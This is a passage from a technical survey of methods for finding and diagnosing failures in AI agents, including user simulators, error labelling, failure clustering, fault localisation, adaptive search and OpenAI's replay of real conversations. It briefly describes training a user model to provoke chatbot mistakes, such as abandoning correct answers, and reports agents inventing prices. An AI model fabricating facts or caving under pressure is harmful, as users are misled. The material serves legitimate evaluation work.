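
| Agent | Progress, expert | Progress, non-expert | Best area, expert | Best area, non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 67% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
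| Mistral NeMo | 67% | 36% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 55% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Large | 54% | 51% | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 53% | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Every agent has a smaller area with the non-expert, but this is partly built into the test, because a user who holds back information makes any agent take more turns. Taking the best of 20 runs also hides failures, since an agent that completes a task 10% of the time has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of completing it at least once in 20 runs.

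Average progress is more useful for a failure map. With only 21 tasks, most of the differences between users are small enough to be chance. If the effect of the user varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 points, and only Mistral NeMo's drop of 31 points exceeds that. But in the 25 retail tasks, Mistral NeMo made 57% progress with the expert and 58% with the non-expert, so it doesn't have a general problem with vague users. Something about the airline tasks also matters, but it can't be identified from the averages.

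An agent can do worse with an expert user than with a non-expert. GPT-4o mini completed 16 of the 21 airline tasks at least once with the non-expert and 13 with the expert. Chong and colleagues found conversations in which the expert gave all the information in the first message and the agent then lost track and made things up.

The gap between users also depends on which model plays them. When GPT-4.1 played the user, the GPT-4.1 agent's best area was 0.17 lower for the non-expert than for the expert. When GPT-5 played the user, the same agent's gap was only 0.02. Chong and colleagues think a more capable model behaves more like an expert even when told not to.

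### From errors to advice

To find out what went wrong, TED has the judge grade every note several times and explain each verdict. A language model then writes a short error label for each note that at least one verdict marked as missed. If the verdicts disagree, it labels each explanation and chooses the most common label. Finally, it merges similar labels into broader categories but keeps errors that involve different tools separate. Because a note needs only one negative verdict to get an error label, some of the labeled errors may be the judge's rather than the agent's.

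In one airline task, 10 of GPT-4o mini's 20 runs met 60% of the notes and another seven met 40%. The runs kept missing the same note, which required the agent to cancel a particular reservation. In one run, the agent hadn't checked that the existing ticket was basic economy, so it tried to reschedule the flight without cancelling the old booking. In another, it invented a price of $2,613, higher than the real one, and never made the new booking. TED listed four errors for that run, but three followed from the invented price, so a count of errors can make one early mistake look like several weaknesses.

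People who independently labelled the errors disagreed with TED on 19% to 23% of the airline notes and 6% to 23% of those from ToolSandbox, a set of phone-assistant tasks. The totals match those in a separate check of the judge, so they seem to include notes that the agent met, where there was no error to describe. The disagreement about actual errors is therefore probably higher.

Chong and colleagues then added the errors to the agents' instructions, either directly or after a person had rewritten them as advice. With rewritten advice, GPT-4.1's best progress per turn on ToolSandbox rose from 0.84 to 0.91 with experts and from 0.73 to 0.83 with non-experts. For the airline, adding the errors directly raised GPT-4o mini's average progress by up to 9 points, but other combinations of agent and advice got worse.

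The airline test used only five tasks, which the researchers picked for their low progress, and the paper mentions no held-out tasks. Some of the gain could come from hints that help with those tasks but not with new ones. One piece of rewritten advice tells the agent to check all requirements before changing a flight and to ask when unsure. Even if that helps, it doesn't prove that the diagnosed error caused the failures, since almost any agent might benefit from being more careful.

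A comparison with HiTEC-ICL partly addresses this. HiTEC-ICL is an existing method that gives the agent a checklist of generic errors, such as leaving out a required parameter. Replacing these with the errors TED identified clearly helped GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks, so the specific content of the advice mattered there. The replacement made no consistent difference to GPT-4.1. TED provides a description that engineers can act on, but it doesn't establish that the described behaviour causes the failures.

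### When the categories depend on the settings

Evaluators with thousands of runs may prefer to let a program find the categories. OpenAI demonstrates this in a cookbook on "macro evals", evaluations that look for patterns across many runs. The cookbook uses 1,000 simulated orders for electric cars, of which 992 left a complete record. In each run, one agent passes work to specialists in areas such as pricing, supply and factory scheduling. The testing tool Promptfoo then grades the run on five questions, including whether the final decision was sound and whether the order needed human review.

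The next step turns each run's trace (the record of its messages, tool calls and handoffs) into a short summary. A clustering program groups similar summaries, and an engineer reads examples from the most important group. The stated goal is to find a few patterns worth inspecting rather than a perfect list of failures. With the default setting, a group needs at least 24 traces, or 2.4% of the total, so rarer failures can't form their own group.

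The groups also depend on what the summaries include. OpenAI's summaries include the type of order and how the run ended, so a group that consists mostly of failed orders with substituted parts may reflect the words "substitution" and "failed" more than anything the agents did. It would be fairer to test whether a behaviour is associated with failure by leaving both labels out of the summaries and comparing the groups with them after clustering.

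*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the settings can change the result. The system collects failures from agents that code, browse or handle customer requests, then groups those with similar explanations. Failures form a group only if they are more similar to one another, on average, than any of them is to a failure outside the group. One setting determines how large this difference must be.

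The number of kinds of failure an engineer would report depends on the required gap. In a set of 961 failures, there were 23 groups with no required gap, and one of them contained 650 failures because chains of similar pairs had linked very different errors. A gap of 0.05 produced 505 groups. A gap of 0.20 produced 665, of which only 38 contained more than one failure.

On the full set of 1,244 failures, lowering the gap from 0.05 to 0.02 raised the number of groups shared by several agents from 13 to 27. Huang and colleagues chose 0.02 partly because it finds more shared groups. The descriptions fitted new failures almost equally well at both settings, with 89.3% and 88.5% agreement according to a judge model, so we can't use this check to tell how many weaknesses the agents share.

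The individual descriptions seem fairly accurate. Two people accepted 90% of the descriptions assigned to 30 failures and correctly rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones. But a good description of an error doesn't show how common it is or what triggers it. The group sizes also depend on which tasks were chosen. In the part of the study broken down by task, about 94% of the groups came from five tasks.

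### Which steps occur mainly in failed runs?

Beyond describing failures, we can look for their causes by comparing failed runs with successful ones. Programmers have long used this method, called spectrum analysis, to find faults in software. A line of code is suspicious if tests that run it usually fail and tests that skip it usually pass. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied the method to systems in which several agents work together.

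The Ochiai formula is a common way to score suspicion. If a step occurs in *f* of *F* failed runs and in *s* successful ones, its score is:

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{f}{\sqrt{F \times (f+s)}}$$

Suppose a bank's agent handles the same disputed charge 40 times and fails 10 times. These counts are invented:

| Step | Failed runs (of 10) | Successful runs (of 30) | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises for being unable to help | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
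| Guesses the date of the charge | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Opens the wrong account | 5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Reads the dispute policy | 10 | 30 | 0.50 |

The score for guessing the date is 8/√(10 × 10) = 0.80, and the score for a step in every run is 10/√(10 × 40) = 0.50. The apology gets the highest score even though it results from the failure. The formula doesn't use the order of events, so it can't distinguish a cause from a consequence. Opening the wrong account always leads to failure in this example, but it ranks below guessing the date because it occurs in only half of the failed runs.

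A step that occurs in every run gets a score equal to the square root of the failure rate. If a task fails 90% of the time, that score is about 0.95, so routine steps look highly suspicious in the cells that evaluators most want to understand. The ranking is also unreliable with few runs. Suppose the records contain 50 steps that each have a 50% chance of occurring in any run, whatever the outcome. With two failed runs and three successful ones, each step has a 1 in 32 chance of occurring in both failures and no successes, so we should expect one or two to get a perfect score by luck.

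Ge and colleagues therefore replay a failed task 20 times. A language model splits the record of each run into combinations of an agent, its action and the resulting state, such as a web-search agent running a badly worded query and getting the wrong results. It then merges combinations that mean the same thing, because counting works only if the same step has the same name in every run. This merging is a form of clustering, so the ranking depends on how finely the model separates the actions.

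Their score for a combination is:

$$S = \alpha \times K \times (1+\beta) \times (1+\gamma)$$

*K* is the average of the share of failed runs that contain the combination and the failure rate among all runs that contain it. It is (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8 for guessing the date and (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 for a step in every run. A run counts for slightly less if the combination occurs in it more than once. β is the combination's share of everything that agent did, and γ is the share of the agent's runs in which the combination occurred. β and γ keep rarely active agents from being overlooked.

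The factor α raises the score of combinations that the original failed run repeated, since these systems often retry the same bad action. With the paper's settings, α is 1 for a combination that occurred once and about 7.6 for one that occurred twice. The formula can therefore rank a harmless repeated step above a perfect predictor of failure. For example, if a routine planning step occurs twice in each of the 40 runs and the planning agent is active in every run, the step scores at least 7.6 × 0.625 × 2 = 9.5. A step that occurs once in each failed run and never in a successful one scores at most 4.

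To test their method, Ge and colleagues scored only its first choice for each of 184 failures in which human experts had marked the responsible agent and action.

| Method | Found the agent | Found the action |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o reading the record (best result in each column) | 54.6% | 19.7% |
| Ochiai formula | 54.3% | 21.7% |
| Ge and colleagues' score | 57.6% | 29.3% |

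The new score found the right action in 54 cases, compared with 40 for Ochiai and about 36 for GPT-4o. It found the right agent in only about six more cases than GPT-4o, which could be chance. Newer models may also read the records better.

Most of the score's advantage over GPT-4o comes from one hand-built system, based on Magentic-One, which produced 58 of the 184 failures. The score found the right action in 24 of those cases and GPT-4o in about 5. On the other 126 failures, which came from automatically generated systems, GPT-4o did slightly better when it was given the correct answer to the task (25.5% compared with 23.8%).

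Some tasks may have failed in every replay, which Ge and colleagues give as the main reason another standard formula, Tarantula, found the right action in only 2.2% of cases. They don't report how many tasks this affected. When every run fails, the other formulas still rank the steps, but the ranking mostly shows which steps are common.

A diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, and 248 minutes for the hand-built system. With 5 replays instead of 20, the method still found the right action in about 46 cases, so a team could save most of the replay time with a modest loss of accuracy. The result is a short list of actions that correlate with the failure and may have caused it. To test one, the team would have to rerun the task while preventing that action, for example by giving the agent the date of the charge so it doesn't have to guess.

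### Does the error come back in a new task?

Replaying one task can't show whether the agent would make the same mistake elsewhere. Huang and colleagues address this with what they call probes and failure explanations. A probe is a complete test, with an environment the agent can act in, an instruction, a program that checks the result, and a reference solution. A failure explanation has four parts:

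- what the agent did wrong or left out
- the point in the task at which this happened
- the trigger, meaning the condition that supposedly led to the error
- the action that would have been correct

For example, suppose an agent adds up figures correctly but stops without saving the report. The error is the missing save, which occurs after the calculation. The trigger is the requirement to deliver a file, and the correct action is to write the file.

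The central test uses new tasks, called siblings, that keep the supposed trigger but change the context around it. If the original task was to analyse a spreadsheet, a sibling could be to query a database and save the result. The same agent tries each sibling three times, and a judge model decides whether it made the same mistake. The mistake counts as recurring in a sibling if it appears in at least one run. When there are three or more siblings, Huang and colleagues classify the error as agent behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of them, weak if it recurs in some but fewer than two-thirds, and task-specific if it recurs in none.

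They tested 22 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it, starting with 14 tasks from ten benchmarks. Of 239 explanations, 119 reached the sibling test before the budget ran out, and 94 of those had enough siblings for a verdict:

| Verdict | Explanations | Share of the 94 |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 48 | 51% |
| Weak | 26 | 28% |
| Agent behaviour | 20 | 21% |

Half of the explanations, each drawn from a real failure, therefore failed to predict a single recurrence. That is a good reason not to rewrite an agent's instructions after reading one transcript, but it doesn't prove that those explanations were wrong. A mistake that the agent makes in 10% of runs, whatever the task, has a 39% chance of never appearing in nine runs (0.9⁹), and would then count as task-specific. A mistake that it makes in 30% of runs has a 66% chance of appearing at least once in three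 runs, and therefore a 73% chance of counting as agent behaviour.

Building reliable sibling tests is difficult. In 1,451 attempts to build a test, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates because the reference solution failed or an agent that did nothing passed. A reviewing model rejected another 638, most often because an agent could pass by taking a shortcut. Of 20 accepted tests that the researchers examined by hand, six still had a wrong expected answer or an unclear output format. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, builds and reviews the tests, explains the failures and judges whether they recur, so a misunderstanding at one stage could carry over to the next.

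Huang and colleagues don't report the cost in money. Each candidate test gets at most five rounds of building or 30 minutes. The agents used 365 million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) over 936 runs, or about 390,000 per run. At that rate, testing one explanation with three siblings and three runs each takes about 3.5 million input tokens, plus the tokens the model uses to build and check the siblings. With testing this computationally demanding, 404 of the 565 groups the system found have no sibling test.

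When an error recurs, the test establishes more than a correlation within one task, because the explanation correctly predicted what the agent would do in new ones. But every sibling contains the supposed trigger, so the test can't show whether the error would also occur without it. If an agent forgets to save its work in a third of all tasks for some other reason, such as running out of time, the explanation could pass the test even though the trigger doesn't cause the error. This is more likely with a broad trigger such as "must deliver a file", because so many tasks include it.

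To rule this out, evaluators would also need siblings without the trigger. Suppose a shop's agent seems to fail when customers bring up a second request late, as many did in TIPER's paired conversations. The evaluators could write eight new tasks with two requests each, for a bank, an airline and other businesses. The customer would mention the second request late in four tasks, chosen at random, and at the start in the other four. If the agent failed all four tasks with the late request and none of the others, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a split that clean in the predicted direction happens only once in 70 random assignments when timing makes no difference.

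## Searching for failing regions instead of filling a grid

An experiment like this requires a suspected cause of failure, and a failure map can provide one only if its cells include the combination that makes the agent fail. Adding axes covers more combinations but soon requires too many runs. With four ways of phrasing the request, three languages and five tool conditions, the earlier grid of 80 cells would grow to 4,800, and 20 runs in each would take 96,000 runs. PayPal's persona settings alone allow 5.95 trillion configurations. If only one of the 4,800 cells is bad, 400 runs spread at random have an 8% chance of landing in it at all.

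The alternative is adaptive search, which uses earlier results to choose each new run. One simple method is Thompson sampling, which *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) used to find failures in simulated self-driving. It keeps a beta distribution for each option, based on that option's past failures and successes. Before each run, it draws a random failure rate from every distribution and tries the option with the highest draw. Suppose an agent has failed 3 of 5 runs in one cell and another cell is untried. If these are the only two options, the untried cell gets the next run 43% of the time, so the search favours the cell with known failures but still tests the other. *SAVME* cut the average time to find a failure by a factor of up to 18, though part of that gain came from finding faster simulator settings rather than choosing better scenarios.

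### DeepHyperion and the map of worst examples

Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, used a search to fill a map for testing neural networks. One of their networks read handwritten digits, and the axes measured features of the image, such as how bold or broken the strokes were. The search starts by placing varied images in the cells that match their features, then repeats three steps:

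1. Pick a filled cell at random and slightly change its image.
2. Measure how close the network comes to misreading the new image, by subtracting its confidence in the strongest wrong digit from its confidence in the right one.
3. Put the new image in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the image is closer to failure than the one already there.

The finished map shows the most failure-prone test found in each cell rather than the cell's failure rate. The network classified 99.8% of ordinary test images correctly, yet the search found misclassified images in more than 100 cells for every pair of features. Similarly, if a conversational agent fails 5% of conversations in every cell and the search tries 60 in each, the map will show a failure in about 95% of the cells (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

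Zohdinasab and colleagues also mapped failure rates separately, with Wilson intervals. They outlined cells where more than 80% of tests failed and the interval's lower end was above 65%. With a 95% interval, a cell needs at least eight tests to qualify, and if it has only eight, all of them must fail. But most of these tests were altered copies of images that the search had kept because they were close to failure, so the rates don't apply to the digits people normally write. The search never reached the blank cells.

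### Choosing the next run with a cheap stand-in

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for failures in robots and self-driving cars using two systems. The target is the system that evaluators want to test, and each run on it takes a lot of resources. The proxy is a stand-in that takes fewer resources to run, such as a simulation, but it may fail in different situations from the target. For a customer-service agent, the target could be the agent talking with real people, and the proxy could be the agent talking with simulated people.

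The search begins with a few random runs on the target. A surrogate model, usually a small neural network, learns from them to predict how badly the target would do in scenarios it hasn't yet faced. Each round then has four steps:

1. Keep the candidate scenarios that would add most to the coverage of the space.
2. Among these, keep the ones whose predicted failure score reaches a chosen threshold.
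3. Divide them into as many clusters as the batch has runs, and take the scenario closest to the centre of each.
4. Run these scenarios on the target and retrain the surrogate with the results.

The second step combines the surrogate with the proxy. For a candidate *x*, the search takes *n* nearby scenarios with both a surrogate prediction *r* and a proxy result *s*, and *k* more with only a proxy result:

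$$\mu(x) = \bar r_n + \beta\,(\bar s_k - \bar s_n), \qquad \beta = \frac{k}{n+k}\cdot\frac{\text{Cov}(r,s)}{\text{Var}(s)}$$

This has the same form as the PPI++ correction for judges, but the first term here comes from predictions instead of human labels. The proxy can therefore make the estimate less noisy, but it can't correct a wrong surrogate. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogate may be biased, because it is trained on runs that the search selected.

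The proxy removes more noise when its correlation ρ with the surrogate's predictions is stronger, because the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ²*k*/(*n* + *k*). In one driving test, the correlation was about 0.15 in the regions with failures, which reduces the variance by at most about 2%. In another, it was about 0.5, which reduces the variance by up to 25%.

The coverage term in the first step is a mutual information, which measures how much one unknown reveals about another. The search groups the scenarios it has already tested into clusters. For each candidate, *Z* is the cluster it belongs to, which may be a new one, and *R* is whether testing it would open up new ground:

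$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)$$

*H* is the entropy, or amount of uncertainty. By Parashar and colleagues' formulas, the term should nearly vanish for scenarios far from all clusters, although they write that it favours these as well as scenarios between clusters. With a single cluster, a scenario two spreads from the centre has an 88% chance of belonging to a new cluster, which leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty about *Z*. At four spreads, the chance is 99.97% and the uncertainty is 0.004 bits. The mutual information can't exceed that uncertainty, so the search should expand outwards from tested scenarios rather than jump to distant ones.

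### What 70 runs can find

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a drink can. The scenarios had 19 settings, including the positions of the can, the camera and other objects. Even with two values per setting, a full grid would have 2¹⁹ = 524,288 cells. The search ran the target 70 times, first on 10 random scenarios and then on 60 more in batches of three. It found that visual clutter was the main cause of failure, and that the arm also failed when the camera was too far to either side.

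Without the coverage term, the search did about as well as random choice. Parashar and colleagues explain that each run gave only a success or a failure, so the surrogate depended heavily on the failures among the first ten runs. This is a serious limitation for agents with pass-or-fail tasks. If an agent fails one conversation in ten, ten random runs contain no failures 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the surrogate has no failures to learn from.

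Parashar and colleagues plot the comparison with other methods for the arm without giving counts. In a driving test with 170 runs, 32% of the scenarios their method chose led to failure, compared with 27% for the best rival method and 21% to 23% for random choice. Five more failures per 100 runs is useful, but well short of the "up to 2x" in the paper's abstract.

They also tested a real four-legged robot, with 10 random and 20 chosen runs per search. About 60% of runs failed with their search, compared with 50% with a rival search called BAMS, a difference that chance could explain. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference in severe failures, which was 20% with their search and none with BAMS, although they repeated each search only twice.

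Some of these failures came from the test itself. When the robot had to move fast, it reached the cardboard boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it, which the program recorded as a failure to keep to the commanded speed. A search for high failure scores will find flaws in the test as readily as weaknesses in the system, so Xie and colleagues built integrity checks into TIPER.

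The coverage term has a price. Parashar and colleagues measured it in a test of how well software detects vehicles in road images:

| Version of the search | Runs that failed | Spread of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 0.78 |
| Without the coverage term | 30% | 0.60 |
| Without the coverage term or clustering | 32% | 0.48 |
| Coverage term only | 11% | 0.91 |

The full method found a quarter fewer failures than the version without coverage or clustering, but the ones it found were much more varied. An engineer would probably prefer 24 varied failures to 32 that mostly repeat one another.

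### A coloured area may hold no runs

Parashar and colleagues also published heat maps for the four-legged robot that look like failure maps. Their colours show the surrogate's predictions, not counts of failed runs. Each scenario had three settings, for forward speed, sideways speed and turning. Each two-dimensional map varies two of these and fixes the third at its median.

If we divided such a map into 100 squares, every square would have a colour, but at least 70 would contain none of the 30 runs. A run plotted inside a dark area may not be evidence for that colour, because its third setting could have been very different from the value the map was drawn for. For example, a failure at high forward speed appears as a dot on a map drawn for medium forward speed.

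The surrogate was a network with two layers of eight units and about 113 adjustable numbers, fitted to 30 runs. Many networks could fit those runs but make different predictions in the gaps between them. Parashar and colleagues report 80% accuracy on sets of failures kept for checking. If these sets contain only failures, as their name suggests, a surrogate that predicted failure everywhere would score 100%, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about whether the dark areas are too large. To check a dark area, evaluators need new runs inside it and just outside its edge.

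A surrogate also needs a sensible measure of distance between scenarios, which is hard to define for conversations. A forward speed of 0.5 is between 0.4 and 0.6, but there is no obvious scale for comparing a disputed charge with a lost card. Evaluators can use a language model to convert scenario descriptions into lists of numbers, but scenarios with similar wording may still be difficult for different reasons.

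### Making conversations harder step by step

A search can find conversational failures that fixed tests miss. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write a user's messages, rewarding it whenever the chatbot made a chosen mistake, such as giving up a correct answer when the user challenged it. The trained model caused this mistake in 45% of conversations on average, and memory failures in 19%, while fixed tests found few or none. An early version sent the same message turn after turn, so the researchers added a penalty for repetition and had the model choose a strategy before writing each message.

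*Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2026) describes a system, ATA, that needs no such training. ATA reads the agent's code, interviews its developer and searches the web for problems with similar agents. It then drafts a list of possible weaknesses and lets the developer correct the list. For each weakness, ATA writes a persona and a request, holds a conversation with the agent, scores the result from 1 to 10, and uses the score to set the difficulty of the next test. By default, it holds three conversations per weakness.

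Difficulty also runs from 1 to 10 and starts at 5.5. After a test with difficulty *d* and score *s*, ATA calculates a suggested difficulty *q* and a weight *w*:

$$q = d + 3\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-(s-5.5)/2}} - 1\right), \qquad w = e^{-|s-5.5|/3}$$

It limits *q* to between 1 and 10. The next difficulty is the weighted average of all suggestions so far. Suggestions from scores near 5.5 get the most weight, because very high or low scores are less informative about the agent's limit. If the agent scores 8 on the first test, the second test has a difficulty of 7.2. If it then scores 4 on the second test, the new suggestion is 6.1, and the weighted average sets the third test's difficulty at 6.5.

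Making tests harder after a success and easier after a failure is an efficient way to find the level at which an agent starts to struggle. But it also pushes both strong and weak agents towards middling scores, so the share of failed conversations can't be used to compare them.

Komoravolu and Mrini tested a travel planner and an agent that writes Wikipedia articles, and had ten professional annotators test both with personas of their own. The results for the travel planner were as follows, with higher scores meaning that the agent coped better:

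| Possible weakness | Annotators who reported it | ATA's score |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting or contradicting the context | 7 | 7.2 |
| Handling constraints | 5 | 6.3 |
| Tone | 5 | not tested |
| Structure and formatting | 2 | not tested |
| Speed | 1 | 6.9 |
| Ambiguous references | 0 | 8.2 |
| Contradictory or impossible requests | 0 | 8.9 |
| Nonsensical input | 0 | 8.7 |
| Unsafe or illegal requests | 0 | 5.8 |
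| Changes of topic | 0 | 8.7 |

They conclude that ATA finds more diverse and severe failures than the annotators, but the table only weakly supports this. ATA tested five suspected weaknesses that no annotator reported, and the agent scored above 8 on four of them, so most of the suspicions were wrong. The evidence is better for the Wikipedia agent, which scored only 3.5 on contradictory requests, a problem no annotator mentioned.

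ATA missed problems with tone in both agents, although five annotators noticed them in one agent and three annotators noticed them in the other. Komoravolu and Mrini suggest that language models are less sensitive to such problems. The same system writes and judges each test, so a blind spot would affect both steps.

The researchers also ran ATA without the code analysis and web search. The Wikipedia agent's score for citations fell from 6.0 to 1.7, while its score for keeping track of context rose from 4.3 to 8.5. They take this as evidence that those steps keep the scores accurate. With only three conversations per weakness, though, the particular tests ATA wrote could also have caused changes this large.

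ATA's clearest advantage is speed. A run with 18 conversations took 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators' round took ten days, including scheduling. Komoravolu and Mrini estimate the cost at about $3 per run, but that doesn't match the token counts and prices they report. A run would cost more than $80 at the listed prices per thousand tokens, or about ten cents if the prices are really per million. Even the highest of these figures is far below the roughly $800 they would have paid annotators to test one agent.

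### Why the raw failure rate is too high

Suppose a search finds a troublesome region that makes up 10% of the scenario space. It spends 40 runs there, of which 12 fail, and 10 runs in the rest of the space, of which 1 fails. The raw failure rate is 13/50 = 26%. To estimate the rate for the whole space, evaluators have to weight each part by its size:

$$0.1 \times \frac{12}{40} + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{10} = 0.03 + 0.09 = 12\%$$

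The raw rate is more than twice as high because 80% of the runs came from a tenth of the space. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on a fixed pool of general-knowledge questions and another of school mathematics. The model failed 17.3% of the general-knowledge questions and 7.0% of the mathematics questions when they were picked at random, but 48.0% and 30.0% when a search picked them from the same pools.

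Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. In the invented example, each run outside the region counts 36 times as much as a run inside it, so one more failure outside would raise the estimate from 12% to 21%. The Wilson interval for 1 failure in 10 is 2% to 40%, so even if the region's rate were exactly 30%, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 39%. Fifty random runs would have given a margin of error of about 9 points. The best split for estimating the overall rate would have been about 7 runs inside the region and 43 outside, almost the reverse of what the search did.

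ProEval therefore uses a separate rule for each purpose. To find failures, it picks the most uncertain questions among those the model is likely to get wrong. To estimate the average, it picks the question that would most reduce uncertainty about that average. The second rule can come within one point of the true rate after a handful of questions, but it relies on other models' results on the same questions. Without those results, one version did better than random sampling on only six of nine datasets.

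Evaluators also have to know the weights. If they draw the region's boundary around failures they have already seen, its 30% rate is inflated by regression to the mean, and they need fresh runs to measure it. And if the search always picks the scenario with the highest predicted failure, parts of the space have no chance of being tested, and no weighting can correct for that. A simple safeguard is to choose some runs at random. With 80 of 400 runs chosen this way, evaluators could estimate an overall failure rate near 20% to within 9 points, however the other 320 were chosen.

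### When to search

A search makes sense when there are too many conditions for a grid, runs are expensive, and the aim is to find failures to fix. Earlier results must also help predict where the agent will fail. For example, if an agent does slightly worse as a customer becomes vaguer, the search can try even vaguer customers until the agent fails. But a search is little better than random choice at finding one odd combination that fails when everything around it works perfectly.

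A grid is better for measuring failure rates or comparing agents, personas or versions, because every condition gets a planned number of runs. A search gives each agent different tests, so a higher failure count may only mean the search was luckier, as with TIPER's personas.

Evaluators can also use a search to choose the axes of a small grid. If the search results suggest that vague requests cause failures when a tool is slow, they can test clear and vague requests with fast and slow tools, using new tasks. With 100 independent runs in each of the four cells and failure rates near 20%, the margin of error on the interaction is about 16 percentage points, which is small enough to confirm a large effect.

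A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. If 60 random runs contain no failures, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than about 5% of the time. They can't say this about 60 runs chosen by a search, because the surrogate may have chosen only runs outside the region where the agent fails.

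## From failure in a test to failure in use: OpenAI's replay of real conversations

Weighting each region by its size gives a failure rate for the scenario space, but customers don't spread evenly over that space. A failure map gives every cell the same area, however rarely its combination of conditions occurs in real use. Suppose a bank's map includes these two cells (the numbers are invented):

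| | Share of real conversations | Failure rate | Failures per 100 conversations | Cost of one failure | Cost per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark cell | 0.5% | 60% | 0.3 | £200 | £60 |
| Pale cell | 30% | 8% | 2.4 | £5 | £12 |

The pale cell produces eight times as many failures as the dark one. But if the dark cell's failures are wrongly frozen accounts and the pale cell's are repeated questions, severity reverses the order again. The dark cell does more harm whenever one of its failures is more than eight times as bad as one of the pale cell's. For a whole map, the expected numbers of failures and costs per conversation are:

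$$F = \sum_c w_c f_c, \qquad C = \sum_c w_c f_c s_c$$

Here *w* is a cell's share of real conversations, *f* is its failure rate and *s* is the harm one failure does. Both sums assume that the agent fails real customers in a cell as often as simulated ones. The comparisons with people give reason to doubt this.

Severity is partly a matter of judgment. The scoring guide in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) gives an agent the same mark for "likely mild" harm as for "possible severe" harm, but a bank might well score them differently. The definition of failure can also change how models compare. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the expected number of queries under three definitions of failure, and the ratios between models vary with the definition.

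### How developers really ask for help

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, measured real shares for coding agents. The researchers, at Tencent, took 20,859 sessions from an internally deployed coding assistant and kept the 13,530 in which the code changed. A language model then labelled each developer's opening message by whether it described the symptom clearly or vaguely, and what it said about the cause:

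| | No cause given | Correct cause | Off-target cause | Wrong cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear symptom | 52.98% | 19.03% | 0.90% | 1.46% |
| Vague symptom | 22.93% | 0.91% | 0.20% | 0.24% |

The remaining 1.35% fitted none of these. Off-target and wrong openings contain the same kind of mistake, but in a wrong opening the developer holds on to the idea until a test or the code disproves it. The four cells with a mistaken cause would fill half of a map of these eight styles, although they account for only 2.8% of openings.

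According to Wu and colleagues, most existing tests use a simulated developer who is always clear and correct. Only 19.03% of real sessions open that way, and 0.72% stay that way for five turns in a row on the same issue. The second figure is low partly because most sessions are shorter than five turns. Among those that last five turns, it is 2.81%.

The shares come from one company's tool, and the researchers checked the labels by reading only ten sessions per category. They agreed with every label they checked, but if 26% of a category's labels were wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain no errors 5% of the time. The researchers also excluded sessions without a code change, which removed 35% of the data, possibly including some sessions in which the developer gave up.

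To find out how much the idealised developer matters, the researchers ran four agents on 50 tasks twice. One simulated developer was always clear and correct, while the other changed style from turn to turn as real developers do. An agent scores 1 for solving a task in the first turn, 0.2 less for each further turn, and 0 if it hasn't solved the task after five. (A turn in which the agent doesn't edit the code counts as half.)

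| Agent | Always clear and correct | Changing style | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 | −0.020 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 | −0.076 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 | −0.066 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 | +0.042 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that an idealised user makes a test too easy and raises some agents' scores more than others'. They give no intervals for these changes. The published interval for Astra's overall score implies a standard deviation of about 0.34 between tasks. If its scores on the same task with the two users have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error for a change is about 0.09, which is larger than any change in the table. The four agents also rank in the same order with both users.

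The full set of 72 tasks shows how weighting can change a ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.656 on tasks with a clear opening and 0.388 on tasks with a vague one, while DeepSeek scored 0.516 and 0.604. If both kinds of opening count equally, DeepSeek leads by 0.560 to 0.522. With the real shares of about 75% clear and 25% vague, Fable leads by 0.589 to 0.538. These two agents are the extremes among eleven, and only 17 tasks had a vague opening, so the example is more useful for showing the effect of weighting than for comparing the agents.

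### Letting a new model answer old messages

OpenAI avoids the need to estimate a weight for each cell by testing on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
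2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a judge model count how many replies fall into each known category of misbehaviour.
5. After release, have the same judge count the same categories in the new model's real conversations.

Common requests appear more often than rare ones in a random sample, so the count in step 4 estimates the weighted sum *F* directly. The count gives failures per reply, not per conversation.

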